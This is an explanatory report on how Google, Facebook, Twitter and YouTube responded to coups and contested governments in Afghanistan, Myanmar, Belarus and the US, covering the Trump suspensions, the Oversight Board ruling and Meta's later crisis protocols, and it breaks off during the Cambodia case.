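# How technology companies have responded to coups and contested governments, and what AI developers can learn from it

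## What a company has to decide when a government is contested

Governments do much of their daily work using private technology companies' services, such as email, cloud storage, social media pages and phone networks. When soldiers overthrow a government, insurgents take the capital, or both sides claim to have won an election, those companies must decide whose instructions to follow. They often have only days to decide, usually before any international body has told them who the government is. Several companies faced this choice between 2020 and 2022, in Belarus, the United States, Myanmar and Afghanistan. Their responses are the closest precedent AI developers have as they write rules for similar situations.

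Google's handling of Afghan government email is a good example. The Taliban, an Islamist movement that had fought the US-backed republic for most of two decades, took Kabul on 15 August 2021. About two dozen Afghan government bodies were then using Google's servers for official email, including the ministries of finance, industry, higher education and mines. On 4 September, Reuters' *Exclusive-Google locks Afghan government accounts as Taliban seek emails* (2021) reported, citing one person familiar with the matter, that Google had temporarily locked an unspecified number of government accounts. Google said only that it was "taking temporary actions to secure relevant accounts".

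The old officials and the new rulers each had some claim to these mailboxes. The officials had used them for years, and the mailboxes contained their names and correspondence. The Taliban now held the ministries and wanted the files. According to the full Reuters story, which NDTV republished, the Taliban asked one former employee in late August to preserve the data on his ministry's servers. He did not comply, since that would have given them the previous leadership's communications, and he went into hiding. Chad Anderson, a security researcher who helped Reuters with the story, warned that even a spreadsheet of staff names was dangerous, given reports of reprisals against government workers.

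Google could leave the old officials in their accounts, hand the accounts to the people now running the ministries, or lock everyone out. The lock was probably the least bad option for the first few weeks, because nobody can take back a leaked staff list. But it is hard to keep up for long, because a finance ministry still has to pay teachers, whoever runs it, and its new staff cannot easily do that without its records. The lock also did not protect data on the ministries' own servers, which the Taliban had asked the employee to preserve.

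### Who counts as the government

The customer in this example is presumably the Afghan state, and a state continues to exist when its government changes. Roth (2015), in *Whither Democratic Legitimism?*, describes a government as the state's agent, which asserts rights and incurs obligations that belong to the state. On that view, the mailboxes had the same owner after 15 August, but it was unclear who could now give orders about them.

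A coup is an unconstitutional seizure of power by people inside the state, usually soldiers. The Taliban came from outside the state, and in Belarus in 2020 a sitting president claimed a landslide that the opposition called fraudulent, so neither case was a coup. "Contested government" is a broader term for any government whose right to rule is disputed, at home or abroad.

Myanmar has had a contested government since 1 February 2021. That day, the military overthrew the elected government, detained its leader, Aung San Suu Kyi, alleged widespread election fraud and declared a year-long state of emergency (Islam, 2022, *The Murky State Practice on Recognition of Governments*). On 16 April, members of the parliament elected in November 2020 and representatives of ethnic groups formed a rival National Unity Government. From then on, two bodies claimed to govern the country. The military government,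 or junta, controlled the ministries and the army, while the National Unity Government based its claim on the election result.

Recognition is one state's acceptance of a regime as the government of another country. Each state decides this for itself because international law is "horizontal", as Anderson and Rozenshtein (2025) discuss in *Scott Anderson on How Social Media Platforms Should Handle Unrecognized Regimes*. All states have equal legal standing, and none has the authority to settle who governs for the rest. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, does not decide for them either. When it heard a genocide case against Myanmar in February 2022, it let the junta's representatives speak for the country because it considered the party before it to be the state, not any particular government. Myanmar's seat in the UN General Assembly still belonged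 to an ambassador loyal to the junta's opponents.

Many countries say they no longer recognise governments, only states. Islam lists Switzerland (1945), France and Belgium (1965), the United Kingdom (1980) and Australia (1988), and says the United States moved the same way in the 1970s. These countries still have to decide whom to deal with. In April 2021 the military attaché at Myanmar's embassy in London locked the ambassador out of the building. The British foreign secretary condemned the military's actions but accepted the ambassador's removal.

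Diplomats have argued for a century about when to recognise a new government. Under the Tobar doctrine, named after an Ecuadorian foreign minister, states refuse to recognise a government that took power by force until the country has held elections. Under the Estrada doctrine, named after a Mexican foreign minister, states treat a change of government as the country's own affair and deal with whoever controls the territory and can meet its international obligations. Islam wants states to withhold recognition after a coup against an elected government, arguing that a state that declines to judge gives up a way to help the people the army threw out. Roth doubts that democracy can be a general test, because sincere democrats have taken opposite sides in many crises, from Algeria in 1992 to Honduras in 2009.

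In practice, the default test is effective control, meaning actual command of a country's territory and institutions, whatever the regime's legal title. Anderson divides this into whether most of the public goes along with the regime, willingly or not, and whether its hold looks likely to last. Because durability matters, other states can reasonably wait for a while before deciding. A company with a locked mailbox may want to wait too, but it starts receiving requests immediately. Roth acknowledges that outsiders have sometimes set effective control aside, as in Haiti (1991–94) and Sierra Leone (1997–98), where governments with very different politics agreed that the population had rejected its rulers. Such broad agreement is rare, and a company can't create it alone.

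A de facto authority is a body that governs a territory but that other states do not recognise as the lawful government. Most states have regarded the Taliban as one since 2021. IANS's *Days after celebrating 5 years of uninterrupted rule in Afghanistan* (2026) reported that only Russia had recognised them, and that about two dozen states maintained working diplomatic ties without recognising them.

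Recognition matters to companies because it can change who controls a state's property. Roth notes that when major states recognised Libya's armed opposition in 2011, it gained access to Libyan state assets in foreign banks while the war was still undecided. President Obama called Syria's opposition coalition the legitimate representative of the Syrian people in December 2012, but the State Department explained the next day that this was "a political step, not a legal step", and the coalition gained no standing to act for the Syrian state.

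When governments do not say which side they recognize, courts may have to choose. Islam describes *Sierra Leone v Barclays*, in which a British court had to decide whether a junta controlled Sierratel, the state telephone company. The court decided for the ousted government because the junta did not hold the whole country, had no constitutional basis and lacked the ousted government's international support. Google faced a similar question but had no judge to ask in the first week. Anderson complains that lawyers had developed practices for state property over many decades, but nobody had fully applied them to social media accounts.

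### What international bodies had decided when the companies acted

Some regional organisations issue regional rulings, which are formal findings that a government changed hands unconstitutionally, and they normally suspend the country as well. The African Union does this for coups, rebel takeovers and incumbents who refuse to leave after losing an election. It suspended Mali on 19 August 2020, the day after soldiers detained the president. The Organization of American States has a similar procedure under its 2001 Democratic Charter, which requires a two-thirds vote for suspension, and it suspended Honduras within a week of the June 2009 coup. A company can cite a regional ruling as an outside judgement that the takeover was unlawful, but the ruling doesn't settle who should get access to government accounts, such as the finance ministry's email.

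Myanmar, Afghanistan and Belarus belong to neither organisation. The United States belongs to the Organization of American States, which made no such finding about it in January 2021.

| Where and when companies acted | What had happened | What international bodies had decided by then | What came later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarus, September 2020 | Disputed presidential election, 9 August | EU leaders had rejected the result on 19 August; no UN ruling | On 24 September the EU declared that the president's new term lacked democratic legitimacy |
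| United States, January 2021 | Crowd stormed the Capitol, 6 January | No ruling; Congress certified the election result on 7 January | No ruling; the new president took office on 20 January |
| Myanmar, February 2021 | Coup, 1 February | The UN Human Rights Council had deplored the removal of the elected government on 12 February; no ruling on who governed | ASEAN's Five-Point Consensus, 24 April; UN deferred the question of the seat in December |
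| Afghanistan, August 2021 | Taliban took Kabul, 15 August | No ruling on who governed; UN sanctions on the Taliban dated from 1999 | UN deferred the question of the seat in December |

Belarus is the only one of the four cases where a group of governments had already rejected the claim to power itself, and Belarus does not belong to that group.

More than five years after the coup, a company looking to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), Myanmar's regional bloc, would find a condition for the country's return to full political representation but no decision on who governs it. That condition is the bloc's Five-Point Consensus, which called for an end to violence, talks among all parties, a special envoy to mediate, a visit by that envoy and humanitarian aid. The plan contained no finding about who governed, and the junta's leader, Min Aung Hlaing, attended the meeting that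 produced it. Myanmar Now's *Myanmar’s Min Aung Hlaing remains barred from ASEAN summit despite assuming presidency* (2026) reported on 11 November that the bloc was still keeping him out. Four days later, according to Reuters' *ASEAN keeps Myanmar restrictions but opens path to political return* (2026), ASEAN's leaders said they might gradually restore full representation if Myanmar made progress on the plan.

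The UN has come closest to choosing between rival governments, though it did so by deferring the decision. A Credentials Committee of nine states, always including China, Russia and the United States, examines who may represent each member in the General Assembly. The Taliban asked for Afghanistan's seat on 20 September 2021 (Dawn, 2021), and Myanmar's junta also put forward its own envoy. The committee deferred both decisions on 1 December (Besheer, *UN Committee*, 2021). The General Assembly agreed on 6 December without a vote, so the ambassadors whom the ousted governments had appointed stayed in place (UN News, *General Assembly defers decision on Afghanistan and Myanmar seats*). A deferral during the Taliban's first period in power, from 1996 to 2001, likewise left the seat with the envoy of the government they had toppled (Nichols).

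The Assembly approved another deferral on 16 December 2022. Cyprus Mail (2022) reported it along with a similar deferral over Libya. On 13 September 2026 Myanmar's military-backed government announced that it had revoked the status of the ambassador, Kyaw Moe Tun, whom it says it dismissed on 27 February 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Myanmar government revokes status and seeks action against UN envoy* (2026). The committee deferred again on 2 December 2026, and DVB's *Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun retains Myanmar’s seat at the United Nations* (2026) reported that he keeps the seat.

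A deferral resembles Google's lock in that nobody has to name a winner, but the UN's deferral left the old envoys in place, while a locked mailbox shuts out both sides. Suhail Shaheen, the Taliban's nominee, objected that the committee had deprived Afghans of a legitimate right, and the junta's spokesman said that the decision did not reflect the reality on the ground. For companies, the spokesman had a point, because the UN seat is a poor guide to who will be sending them orders. A phone company that relied on it would be recognizing a government that could neither license its network nor protect its staff.

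### What a company can do

Companies have more options than staying or leaving:

- They can remove individual posts.
- They can suspend an account, for a time or for good, as Facebook did with President Trump's.
- They can freeze an official account, as Google reportedly did, or transfer it to the new rulers.
- They can grant or refuse an authority request, which is a government's demand that a company hand over data, block content or cut service.
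- They can end a contract, as the network equipment maker Sandvine did in Belarus.
- They can leave the country, as the Norwegian phone company Telenor did when it sold its network in Myanmar.

Some of these decisions force a company to take a position on who governs, and others hardly do. A platform can delete a call to violence without any view on the author's right to office, but transferring a ministry's page to new officials means accepting, at least for that purpose, that they now run the ministry. Requests from authorities are harder to classify, because a company may think a junta's order has no lawful basis and still have engineers in the country whom the junta can arrest. Leaving the country doesn't end the problem either, since somebody has to take over the equipment and the customer records.

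### The outside standards that companies cite

Companies seldom want to say they have judged a government's legitimacy themselves, so they point to rules others wrote. Sanctions lists have the most legal force. A government, or the UN Security Council, publishes the names of people and organisations, and companies within its jurisdiction must restrict or stop dealings with them. Most of the large platforms are American and must follow US sanctions law, and the Taliban are on both a US list and the UN's. A list is quick to consult, but its authors usually had a purpose other than deciding who governs. The US Treasury sanctioned Min Aung Hlaing over human rights abuses in December 2019, more than a year before he led the coup in Myanmar. The Taliban's listing dates from the years when they hosted al-Qaeda, and when they took Kabul it applied to the people running the country's hospitals and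 water supply.

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011, start from the people a business might harm. States have a duty to protect human rights, companies have a responsibility to respect them, and victims should have access to a remedy. A company's main task is human rights due diligence, the continuing process of finding, reducing and accounting for harm linked to its business. If a customer or partner causes the harm, the company should use whatever influence it has. If it has none and can't get any, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing the harm that ending it might do. Where local law conflicts with human rights, the company should obey the law but honour the rights as far as it can.

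None of this gives a test for who the government is, which may be an advantage. Google would not have needed to decide whether the Taliban were the government to see that handing over staff lists could get people killed. But the Principles are not binding in themselves, and a company does most of the weighing itself, often without publishing it.

The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises provide some of the missing review. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, first issued them in 1976, added a human rights chapter modelled on the Guiding Principles in 2011 and updated them in 2023. Each government that signs up must run a National Contact Point, an office that receives complaints about companies from unions, campaign groups and affected people. If the office accepts a complaint, it offers mediation, and if that fails, it can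 publish its view of whether the company followed the Guidelines. It can't fine anyone or order a company to stop, and a case can take years, far longer than the company took to make the decision in dispute. Myanmar civil society groups filed a complaint against Telenor in 2021, while the company was still trying to complete the sale of its Myanmar business.

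## The suspension of President Trump in January 2021

Of the four cases, the United States was the easiest for a company to interpret. Joe Biden had won the November 2020 election, all 50 states had certified their results, and courts had rejected claims of fraud in more than 70 cases. President Donald Trump still insisted that he had won. But he remained the lawful president until 20 January, so the companies were suspending a sitting head of state, not a usurper. They did so because of what he might do in his last two weeks in office.

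### From 6 to 12 January

On 6 January Congress met to count the electoral votes, the last formal step before the inauguration. Trump had used his Facebook page to advertise a protest in Washington for that day ("Be there, will be wild!"), and at a rally that morning he told supporters "we're going to the Capitol". Many of them marched there, attacked the police and broke in. Five people died. The timings below are in US Eastern time and come from *Former President Trump's suspension*, a May 2021 ruling by the Oversight Board, which Facebook had set up to review its content decisions.

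At 16:21, during the riot, Trump posted a one-minute video on Facebook and Instagram, which Facebook owned. He repeated his claim of a stolen election and told the crowd to go home, adding "We love you. You're very special." Facebook removed the video 80 minutes later. At 18:07, as police were securing the building, he posted a written statement that said an election victory had been "viciously stripped away from great patriots" and ended "Remember this day forever!" Facebook removed the statement eight minutes later and blocked him from posting for 24 hours.

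That evening, in *Our Response to the Violence in Washington*, Facebook vice presidents Rosen and Bickert (2021) explained that the posts on balance added to the risk of further violence. They also announced that posts attacking the election result would carry a new label stating that Biden "has been elected President with results that were certified by all 50 states". Facebook therefore took a public position on who had won, but it relied on the officials responsible for certifying the count.

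On the morning of 7 January, after Congress had certified the result, Facebook made the block indefinite. It would last at least two weeks, to cover the rest of the transfer of power. Trump's Facebook page and Instagram account stayed visible, but he could not post to them.

On 6 January, Twitter (now X) removed three of Trump's tweets under its election rules, locked his account for 12 hours and threatened a permanent ban for any further breach, according to WHYY's *Twitter locks Trump’s account, warns of ‘permanent suspension’ if violations continue* (2021). Trump deleted several tweets to regain access. On 8 January he tweeted that the "great American Patriots" who had voted for him would have "a GIANT VOICE long into the future", and then that he would not attend the inauguration. That evening Twitter permanently suspended the account for glorifying violence.

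Neither tweet mentions violence. Twitter (2021) based its decision on how people were receiving the tweets "on and off Twitter", and CNN's *Twitter permanently suspends President Donald Trump from its platform* gives the five factors it listed:

- Supporters took Trump's absence from the inauguration as confirmation that the election was not legitimate, and as a retreat from an earlier promise of an "orderly transition".
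- His absence might also suggest to people planning violence that the inauguration was a "safe" target.
- Some readers took "American Patriots" as support for the people who had stormed the Capitol.
- Some took the "GIANT VOICE" tweet as a sign that he would go on shielding those who believed he had won.
- Plans for armed protests were already spreading, including a proposed second attack on the Capitol on 17 January.

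The suspension was a big change for a company that had long given world leaders broad exemptions from its rules on abuse and hate speech (Fortune, 2021).

Twitter treated official government accounts differently from Trump's personal one. It told CNN that it would limit the use of accounts such as @POTUS but would not suspend them unless it had to, and that it would pass them to the new administration. At about 20:30 on 8 January, four tweets appeared on @POTUS in which Trump accused Twitter's staff of coordinating with Democrats to silence him. They disappeared almost immediately. Twitter knew who would take over the official accounts and on what day, because the Constitution fixed both. Google did not have that certainty in Kabul eight months later.

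YouTube acted last, removing new material from Trump's channel on 12 January. According to Associated Press' *YouTube suspends Trump's channel for at least a week* (2021), the company also issued a strike for breaking its policy on inciting violence. DW's *YouTube suspends Donald Trump* (2021) reported that YouTube banned uploads for at least seven days and comments indefinitely.

All three companies acted within a week, each citing its own rules. Adam Sharp, who used to run Twitter's work with governments and elections, told CNN that platforms hesitate until one of them acts, and then the rest follow within minutes. That seems right, and it means their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the companies were watching each other rather than judging independently.

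### Praise for a riot, or an attack on an elected government

Facebook gave two different reasons for the suspension. One was that Trump had broken its standard on dangerous individuals and organisations, which forbids praise or support for people involved in violent events that Facebook has designated. Facebook had designated the storming of the Capitol as such an event. The rule is conduct-based, meaning it restricts people for what they do or post rather than for who they are, so Facebook could apply it without taking a view on who should be president.

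Facebook's other reason was its judgment of the political situation. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote on 7 January that Trump intended to undermine the lawful transfer of power to "his elected successor". He said Facebook had tolerated Trump's controversial posts for years, but the context was now different because it involved "violent insurrection against a democratically elected government".

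Two weeks later Nick Clegg (2021), then Facebook's vice president of global affairs, gave both reasons in *Referring Former President Trump's Suspension From Facebook to the Oversight Board*. He wrote that Facebook's "first priority was to assist in the peaceful transfer of power", but that the policies it had enforced were the ones against inciting violence. Facebook gave the Board a slightly different account, saying that it had relied on the rule against praise. It did not base its decision on its separate standard on violence and incitement.

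The rule against praise explains why Facebook removed the two posts and stopped Trump from posting for a day, since 24 hours was a normal penalty. It explains little about the indefinite ban that followed. Facebook had already removed five earlier posts from his page for breaking its rules, three of them within the past year, without restricting the account. The new breach probably gave Facebook its authority to act, but it made the ban indefinite because it feared he would use the account to contribute to more violence during the transfer of power. It based the minimum term on the constitutional calendar, which no content rule mentions.

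Facebook kept the block in place after the transfer of power on 20 January, so the transfer can't have been its only concern. By then the case for the block was mostly about public safety. Facebook told the Board that violence connected to Trump was still a risk, citing a 27 January warning from the Department of Homeland Security about a "heightened threat environment" in the coming weeks. It also suggested that a permanent ban might be appropriate later, partly because he was no longer president.

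In their statement to the Board, Trump's representatives called the concern for peaceful transitions a "new ad hoc rule" that was "non-existent until after the events that Facebook used to justify it". They were right that no published rule mentioned transfers of power. Zuckerberg could use the phrase "democratically elected government" with some confidence because the states, the courts and Congress had all agreed on who won the election. Facebook would not have such agreement to rely on in Myanmar a month later.

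### What the Oversight Board decided

Facebook referred the case to the Oversight Board on 21 January, the day after Biden took office. The Board is a group of legal experts, human rights scholars, former journalists and former politicians that Facebook created and funds. Facebook must follow the Board's rulings on individual cases but not its policy advice. Platformer's *Facebook kicks Trump to the Oversight Board* noted that the Board had taken its first cases only a month earlier and had not yet decided any.

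Facebook asked the Oversight Board whether it had been right to bar Trump indefinitely, and what it should do about political leaders in general. The Board received 9,666 public comments, of which 9,388 came from the United States and Canada and 19 from sub-Saharan Africa, though its advice would apply to leaders everywhere.

The Board first agreed that Trump had broken Facebook's own rule. He had praised or supported people who were rioting as he posted, with the phrases "We love you. You're very special", "great patriots" and "remember this day forever". Most members saw no need to decide whether he had also broken the standard on violence and incitement.

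The Board then applied the international law on free expression, because Facebook had committed itself to the UN Guiding Principles. Under that law, a restriction must rest on a clear rule, serve a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate to the harm. The Board thought the wording of the praise rule "leaves much to be desired", but found that the riot fell squarely within it. The legitimate aims included protecting public order and people's right to take part in elections and have the result respected. The Board therefore treated the attack on the transfer of power as a harm to voters, and did not need to decide for itself who the government was.

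To judge whether blocking Trump was necessary, the Board used six factors from the Rabat Plan of Action, a UN-supported guide to when speech becomes incitement: the context, the speaker's status, intent, the content and form of the words, their reach, and how imminent the harm is. Most of these favoured blocking him. Trump was president, he had at least 35 million followers on Facebook and 24 million on Instagram, and people were in danger as he posted. The Board said it could not settle what he intended, but that he likely knew or should have known that his words might legitimise violence. It described his appeals for peace as "seemingly perfunctory" and too weak to cancel out his praise for the rioters. It concluded that Facebook had been justified in blocking him on 6 January and in extending the block on 7 January.

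But the Board would not accept an indefinite penalty. Facebook's published rules let it remove a post, suspend an account for a set time or disable the account permanently. They did not include an indefinite suspension or criteria for ending one, and Facebook gave the Board no earlier example of such a suspension. The Board called the penalty "indeterminate and standardless" and gave Facebook six months to choose a proper one, based on the severity of the violation and the prospect of future harm. It refused to choose the penalty itself, writing that Facebook "seeks to avoid its responsibilities" by imposing a vague penalty and then asking the Board to resolve it.

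Clegg noted in *Oversight Board Upholds Facebook's Decision to Suspend Donald Trump's Accounts* that this left the length of the ban undecided. That must have frustrated Facebook, which had asked for an answer, but the Board had a good reason to refuse. If it had invented its own term for the ban, Trump would again have received a penalty that was not in any published rule.

#### Heads of state and the minority's view

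The Board recommended that Facebook apply the same rules to political leaders as to other users, but pay more attention to context when the user is powerful. Heads of state can do more harm than other people because their position gives their words weight and may lead followers to think they can act with impunity. The Board said that if a leader repeatedly posts messages that risk harm, Facebook should suspend the account for a fixed period long enough to protect people and deter a repeat. Before the suspension ends, Facebook should check whether the danger has passed, and if it hasn't, it can impose another fixed term. In serious cases it may delete the account. When harm is imminent, preventing it should take priority over a post's news value.

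The Board also told Facebook to resist governments that want it to silence their opponents. It said Facebook should quickly send leaders' posts to specialists who know the local language and politics and are protected from political and commercial pressure. This advice matters most where the government is contested, since a ruler who wants an opponent's account closed can easily call the opponent a danger to public order.

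A minority of members would also have found a breach of the violence and incitement standard. They thought the penalty should reflect Trump's conduct before the election, including his post during the 2020 racial justice protests that "when the looting starts, the shooting starts". Before letting him return, they wanted Facebook to be satisfied that he had stopped making the kind of unfounded fraud claims that led to the suspension, and to aim to have him withdraw his praise for the rioters. The majority left such matters to its non-binding recommendations, and Facebook later let him back without either condition.

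#### The questions Facebook would not answer

The Board put 46 questions to Facebook, which declined to answer seven of them and answered two only in part. The unanswered questions included:

- how the News Feed and other features had affected the visibility of Trump's posts, and whether Facebook had studied or planned to study those design choices in connection with 6 January
- rule-breaking content from his followers
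- the suspension of other political figures and the removal of other content
- whether political officeholders or their staff had contacted Facebook about the suspension
- whether suspending an account affects advertisers' ability to target its followers.

Facebook replied that some of this information was not reasonably required for the decision, some was not technically feasible to provide, and some was protected by legal privilege or raised privacy and safety concerns. The Board said that without the answers on design, it was hard to assess whether milder steps, taken earlier, might have been enough. The question about officeholders was also important because Trump was accusing the platforms of working with his opponents, and a clear answer from Facebook could have supported or weakened that accusation.

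The Board also had doubts about Facebook's earlier enforcement. Facebook said it had never had a more permissive general rule for political leaders and had never used its newsworthiness allowance to leave up any of Trump's content. But it also had a system called cross-check, which gave some high-profile accounts an extra internal review before it enforced a rule against them. Reviewers or automated tools initially marked 20 of Trump's posts as violations, and Facebook later decided that they did not break its rules. Those decisions may all have been correct, but the Board noted that a different process can produce different results even under the same rules.

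The Oversight Board recommended that Facebook investigate how its design and policies might have contributed to the fraud narrative and the violence. Tech Policy Press' *Facebook says elected officials should investigate its role in January 6* reported that the company declined to open a new investigation, pointing to its existing work with 20 outside academics and calling on elected officials to lead an inquiry. Facebook was more receptive to the Board's last proposal, which was to publish a policy for crises in which the normal process would not prevent imminent harm. The Board wanted this policy to limit emergency action and require a review within a fixed time. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta later in 2021, wrote a protocol for public figures during civil unrest.

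### The objections

Clegg acknowledged critics who believed that Facebook should have banned Trump long before and that social media had helped produce the violence. Civil rights groups that had complained about the platforms for years welcomed Twitter's decision. Feldstein (2021) urged the Board not to reverse Facebook's ban in *Overturning Trump’s Facebook Ban Would Set a Dangerous Precedent*.

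Clegg described a second group of critics, who saw the ban as an exercise of unaccountable corporate power over political speech. He conceded that even people who supported the suspension might be uneasy that a technology company could silence an elected leader.

Clegg largely agreed. He wrote that it would be better if "democratically accountable lawmakers" agreed the framework for such decisions, but that Facebook could not avoid making the decisions while there were no such laws. This is reasonable, since a law would have given Facebook a clearer rule and a penalty with an end date. But somebody would still have had to apply the law within hours, and on 6 January the user in question was the head of the executive branch. Waiting for lawmakers would be even worse in a country where soldiers have just dissolved the parliament.

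Trump's representatives argued that both posts had called for peace and that no reasonable observer could read them as incitement. They denied any serious link between his speech and the break-in, which they blamed mostly on "outside forces". They also asked the Board to defer to American law, and more generally to the legal principles of any country a leader governs or has governed. They listed exceptions based on a country's respect for the rule of law, its protection of rights and how it makes and reviews its laws.

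The proposal is interesting, but its exceptions create a problem. Without them, a junta could write the rules that platforms apply to its own posts, but the exceptions require the company to judge whether a country's legal system deserves deference. That is very close to the judgment about legitimacy that the proposal was supposed to avoid. The Board answered that the First Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that protects free speech, does not govern private companies, though the Board found the international principles similar to it in many respects.

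Trump made the constitutional argument again in court when he sued Facebook, Twitter and YouTube in 2021. According to Michigan Public's *Meta agrees to pay Trump $25 million to settle lawsuit* (2025), the Facebook suit alleged First Amendment violations and "impermissible censorship". The usual legal reply is that these are private businesses whose users accept their terms. The Indiana Lawyer's *Meta agrees to pay $25 million to settle lawsuit from Trump* adds that Section 230 of a 1996 law lets platforms moderate what users post if they act in good faith. According to CNN (2025), Judge James Donato dismissed the Twitter case in May 2022, finding that the company had not infringed Trump's First Amendment rights, and Trump appealed.

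### How the accounts came back

In June 2021 Facebook replaced the indefinite suspension with a two-year one, after which it would let Trump back only "if the risk to public safety has receded". Two years was the maximum penalty under new enforcement rules published the same day. This met the Board's demand for a defined term, but Facebook had written the rule five months after the posts it was punishing. *Facebook executive defends 2-year ban for Trump* (Morales, 2021) reports that Clegg defended the new guidelines by saying they covered public figures' encouragement of violence, not their lies.

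That distinction mattered when the two years ran out. Trump was still claiming on Truth Social, his own platform, that he had won in 2020. Two advocacy groups counted more than 350 posts there that they believed would break Facebook's rules. Representative Adam Schiff and Senator Sheldon Whitehouse wrote to Meta that they had "every reason to believe" he would bring such rhetoric back. Michigan Public's *Meta allows Donald Trump back on Facebook and Instagram* (2023) reported that Clegg nevertheless announced on 25 January 2023 that the risk had "sufficiently receded". Trump would face heavier penalties than before for new violations, up to another two-year suspension, and Meta could limit the spread of posts that added to the kind of risk seen on 6 January. The free-speech group PEN America wrote in *Meta Decision Lifting Trump Suspension To Hinge on How New Guardrails are* that the decision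 appeared to be a reasoned weighing of the threats against the value of public debate. The president of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, called the decision "putting profits above people's safety".

Meta restored the accounts in February 2023 and dropped the special penalties on 12 July 2024, days before the Republican convention (Dawn, *Meta lifts restrictions on Trump's Facebook and Instagram accounts*, 2024). According to The Hill, Meta said that it had never needed to use the penalties and that voters should hear from the presidential nominees "on the same basis". Equal treatment of the nominees is a reasonable principle for an election, but it has little to do with whether the danger had passed.

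In November 2022, Musk polled Twitter's users on whether to restore Trump's account, without applying any risk test. TechSpot reported that 51.8% voted yes, and Musk reinstated the account. The permanent suspension had lasted less than two years, and it ended because the company had a new owner. YouTube restored Trump's channel in 2023.

### The settlements

The lawsuits ended in 2025, after Trump had returned to the presidency. In January Meta agreed to pay $25 million, of which about $22 million would go to his presidential library and the rest to legal fees and other plaintiffs. In February X agreed to pay about $10 million, according to unnamed people cited in GigaLaw's *X Agrees to Pay Trump $10M to Settle Lawsuit Over Deplatforming*. In September YouTube agreed to pay $24.5 million. Associated Press' *YouTube to pay $24.5 million to settle lawsuit* reported that $22 million of this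 was for Trump to contribute to the Trust for the National Mall and the construction of a White House ballroom, and the other $2.5 million was for the other plaintiffs. The three settlements total just under $60 million.

These payments settled lawsuits and do not amount to an admission that the suspensions were wrong. No court had to decide whether the companies had acted unlawfully. Bend Bulletin's *Meta will pay $25 million to settle Trump lawsuit alleging censorship* (2025) called Meta's settlement "a major concession", and commercially it was one, but Meta's spokesman told DW that the agreement did not require the company to admit wrongdoing. In the Twitter case, the company had already won in the trial court, and Trump's appeal was still pending when it paid.

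The timing suggests another explanation. The biggest change since that 2022 ruling was that Trump was president again, with power over the companies he was suing. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *YouTube settles Trump lawsuit for $24.5 million* (2025) reported that Trump's lawyer said the re-election had changed the suits' prospects. Bloomberg Government's *Google to Pay $24.5 Million to End Trump Jan. 6 Ban Lawsuit* (2025) described the YouTube deal as one of several favourable settlements he had secured from technology and media companies since winning the election. Google did not give its reasons, and it may also have wanted to avoid the expense of a trial.

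So the payments are poor evidence of whether the companies were right in January 2021, but better evidence of what it can cost to suspend a leader who later regains power. None of the rules the companies cited in 2021 included that cost as a factor. The terms of X's deal are still secret. In reply to a letter of 9 March 2026, X's Wifredo Fernández wrote that the company "is bound by the confidentiality terms of that agreement".

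## Meta's later rules for leaders, tested in Cambodia

In June 2021, Clegg (2021) admitted that Facebook had lacked adequate procedures for "such unusual events" when it suspended Trump (*In Response to Oversight Board, Trump Suspended for Two Years*). Meta has since adopted two protocols. One sets out how long it may suspend public figures who encourage violence. The other, the Crisis Policy Protocol, guides its wider response when a country becomes dangerous. Meta can apply both without deciding who the lawful government is.

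### The two protocols

Meta's ordinary penalties stop a user from posting for one to 30 days. Meta's *Restricting accounts of public figures during civil unrest* (2023) allows much longer suspensions for public figures. Its definition of a public figure covers state and national officials, candidates for those offices, people with over a million followers and people who receive substantial news coverage. A general who had just seized power would almost certainly qualify, whether or not his claim to office was legitimate.

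The protocol is for public figures who post "during ongoing violence or civil unrest". They must also have broken Meta's content rules "in ways that incite or celebrate ongoing violent events or civil unrest". Meta then chooses a penalty:

- one month without posting for most violations
- six or 12 months for more serious ones, such as linking to a terrorist group's statement just after an attack
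- two years for severe ones.

To decide, Meta may consider how severe the post is, the person's record, their influence over the people committing the violence, and how much physical harm is involved. When a suspension is due to end, Meta consults experts on whether the danger has passed. It can then extend the suspension for further fixed periods, as the Board had recommended in the Trump case. Meta has stated no limit on the number of extensions. People who return face the same heavier penalties and limits on reach that Trump did in 2023. Since July 2024, Meta has periodically reviewed whether the heavier penalties are still necessary for each person.

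Meta's *Crisis Policy Protocol* (2022) describes an internal framework that the company developed, after consulting more than 50 outside experts, to assess the risk of imminent harm and choose a response. It does not give the criteria for declaring a crisis, but Oversight Board cases have revealed some of them. According to the Board's *Brazilian general's speech* (2023), the protocol has three categories of crisis, and "increased law enforcement or military activity" or a planned high-risk election can trigger Category 1.

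Both protocols were still in force in 2026. In August, Meta was publishing a version of the public-figures protocol last updated in November 2024. Meta (2026) wrote in its human rights report that it had applied the Crisis Policy Protocol during 2025 to situations including those in Kashmir and Indonesia.

### Hun Sen's speech

Hun Sen was clearly in control of Cambodia, but his opponents disputed the elections that kept him there. He had been in power since 1985, and his Cambodian People's Party dominated the courts and the army. Before the 2018 election, the Supreme Court dissolved the main opposition party, and Hun Sen's party then won all 125 seats in the National Assembly. In May 2023, two months before the next election, the election committee refused to register the only credible challenger, the Candlelight Party.

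On 9 January 2023 Hun Sen gave a speech at the opening of a road project and streamed it live to his official Facebook page, which had about 14 million followers. According to the Oversight Board's *Cambodian prime minister* (2023), he told opponents who accused his party of stealing votes in the 2022 local elections that they could choose between the "legal system" and "a bat". He also spoke of gathering party supporters to "beat you up", sending gangsters to people's houses and arresting a traitor at midnight. About 22 minutes later he said "we don't incite people and encourage people to use force". The recording stayed on his page, where it drew about 600,000 views.

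Three users reported the video, but Meta's automated systems closed their reports without human review. When the users appealed, two human reviewers found no violation. Meta's policy specialists, reviewing the video separately, decided on 18 January that it broke the rule against threats of violence. They left it up under the newsworthiness allowance, an exception for content whose public interest, in Meta's judgement, outweighs the risk of harm.

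Meta told the Board that most of the 101-minute speech was about ordinary politics and that the threats took up only a few minutes. It considered them "non-specific" and unconnected to any ongoing conflict. It also argued that Cambodians had an interest in hearing their government's threats, especially because the local press had not reported them. But Voice of Democracy, a Cambodian outlet that the government shut down in February, had reported them.

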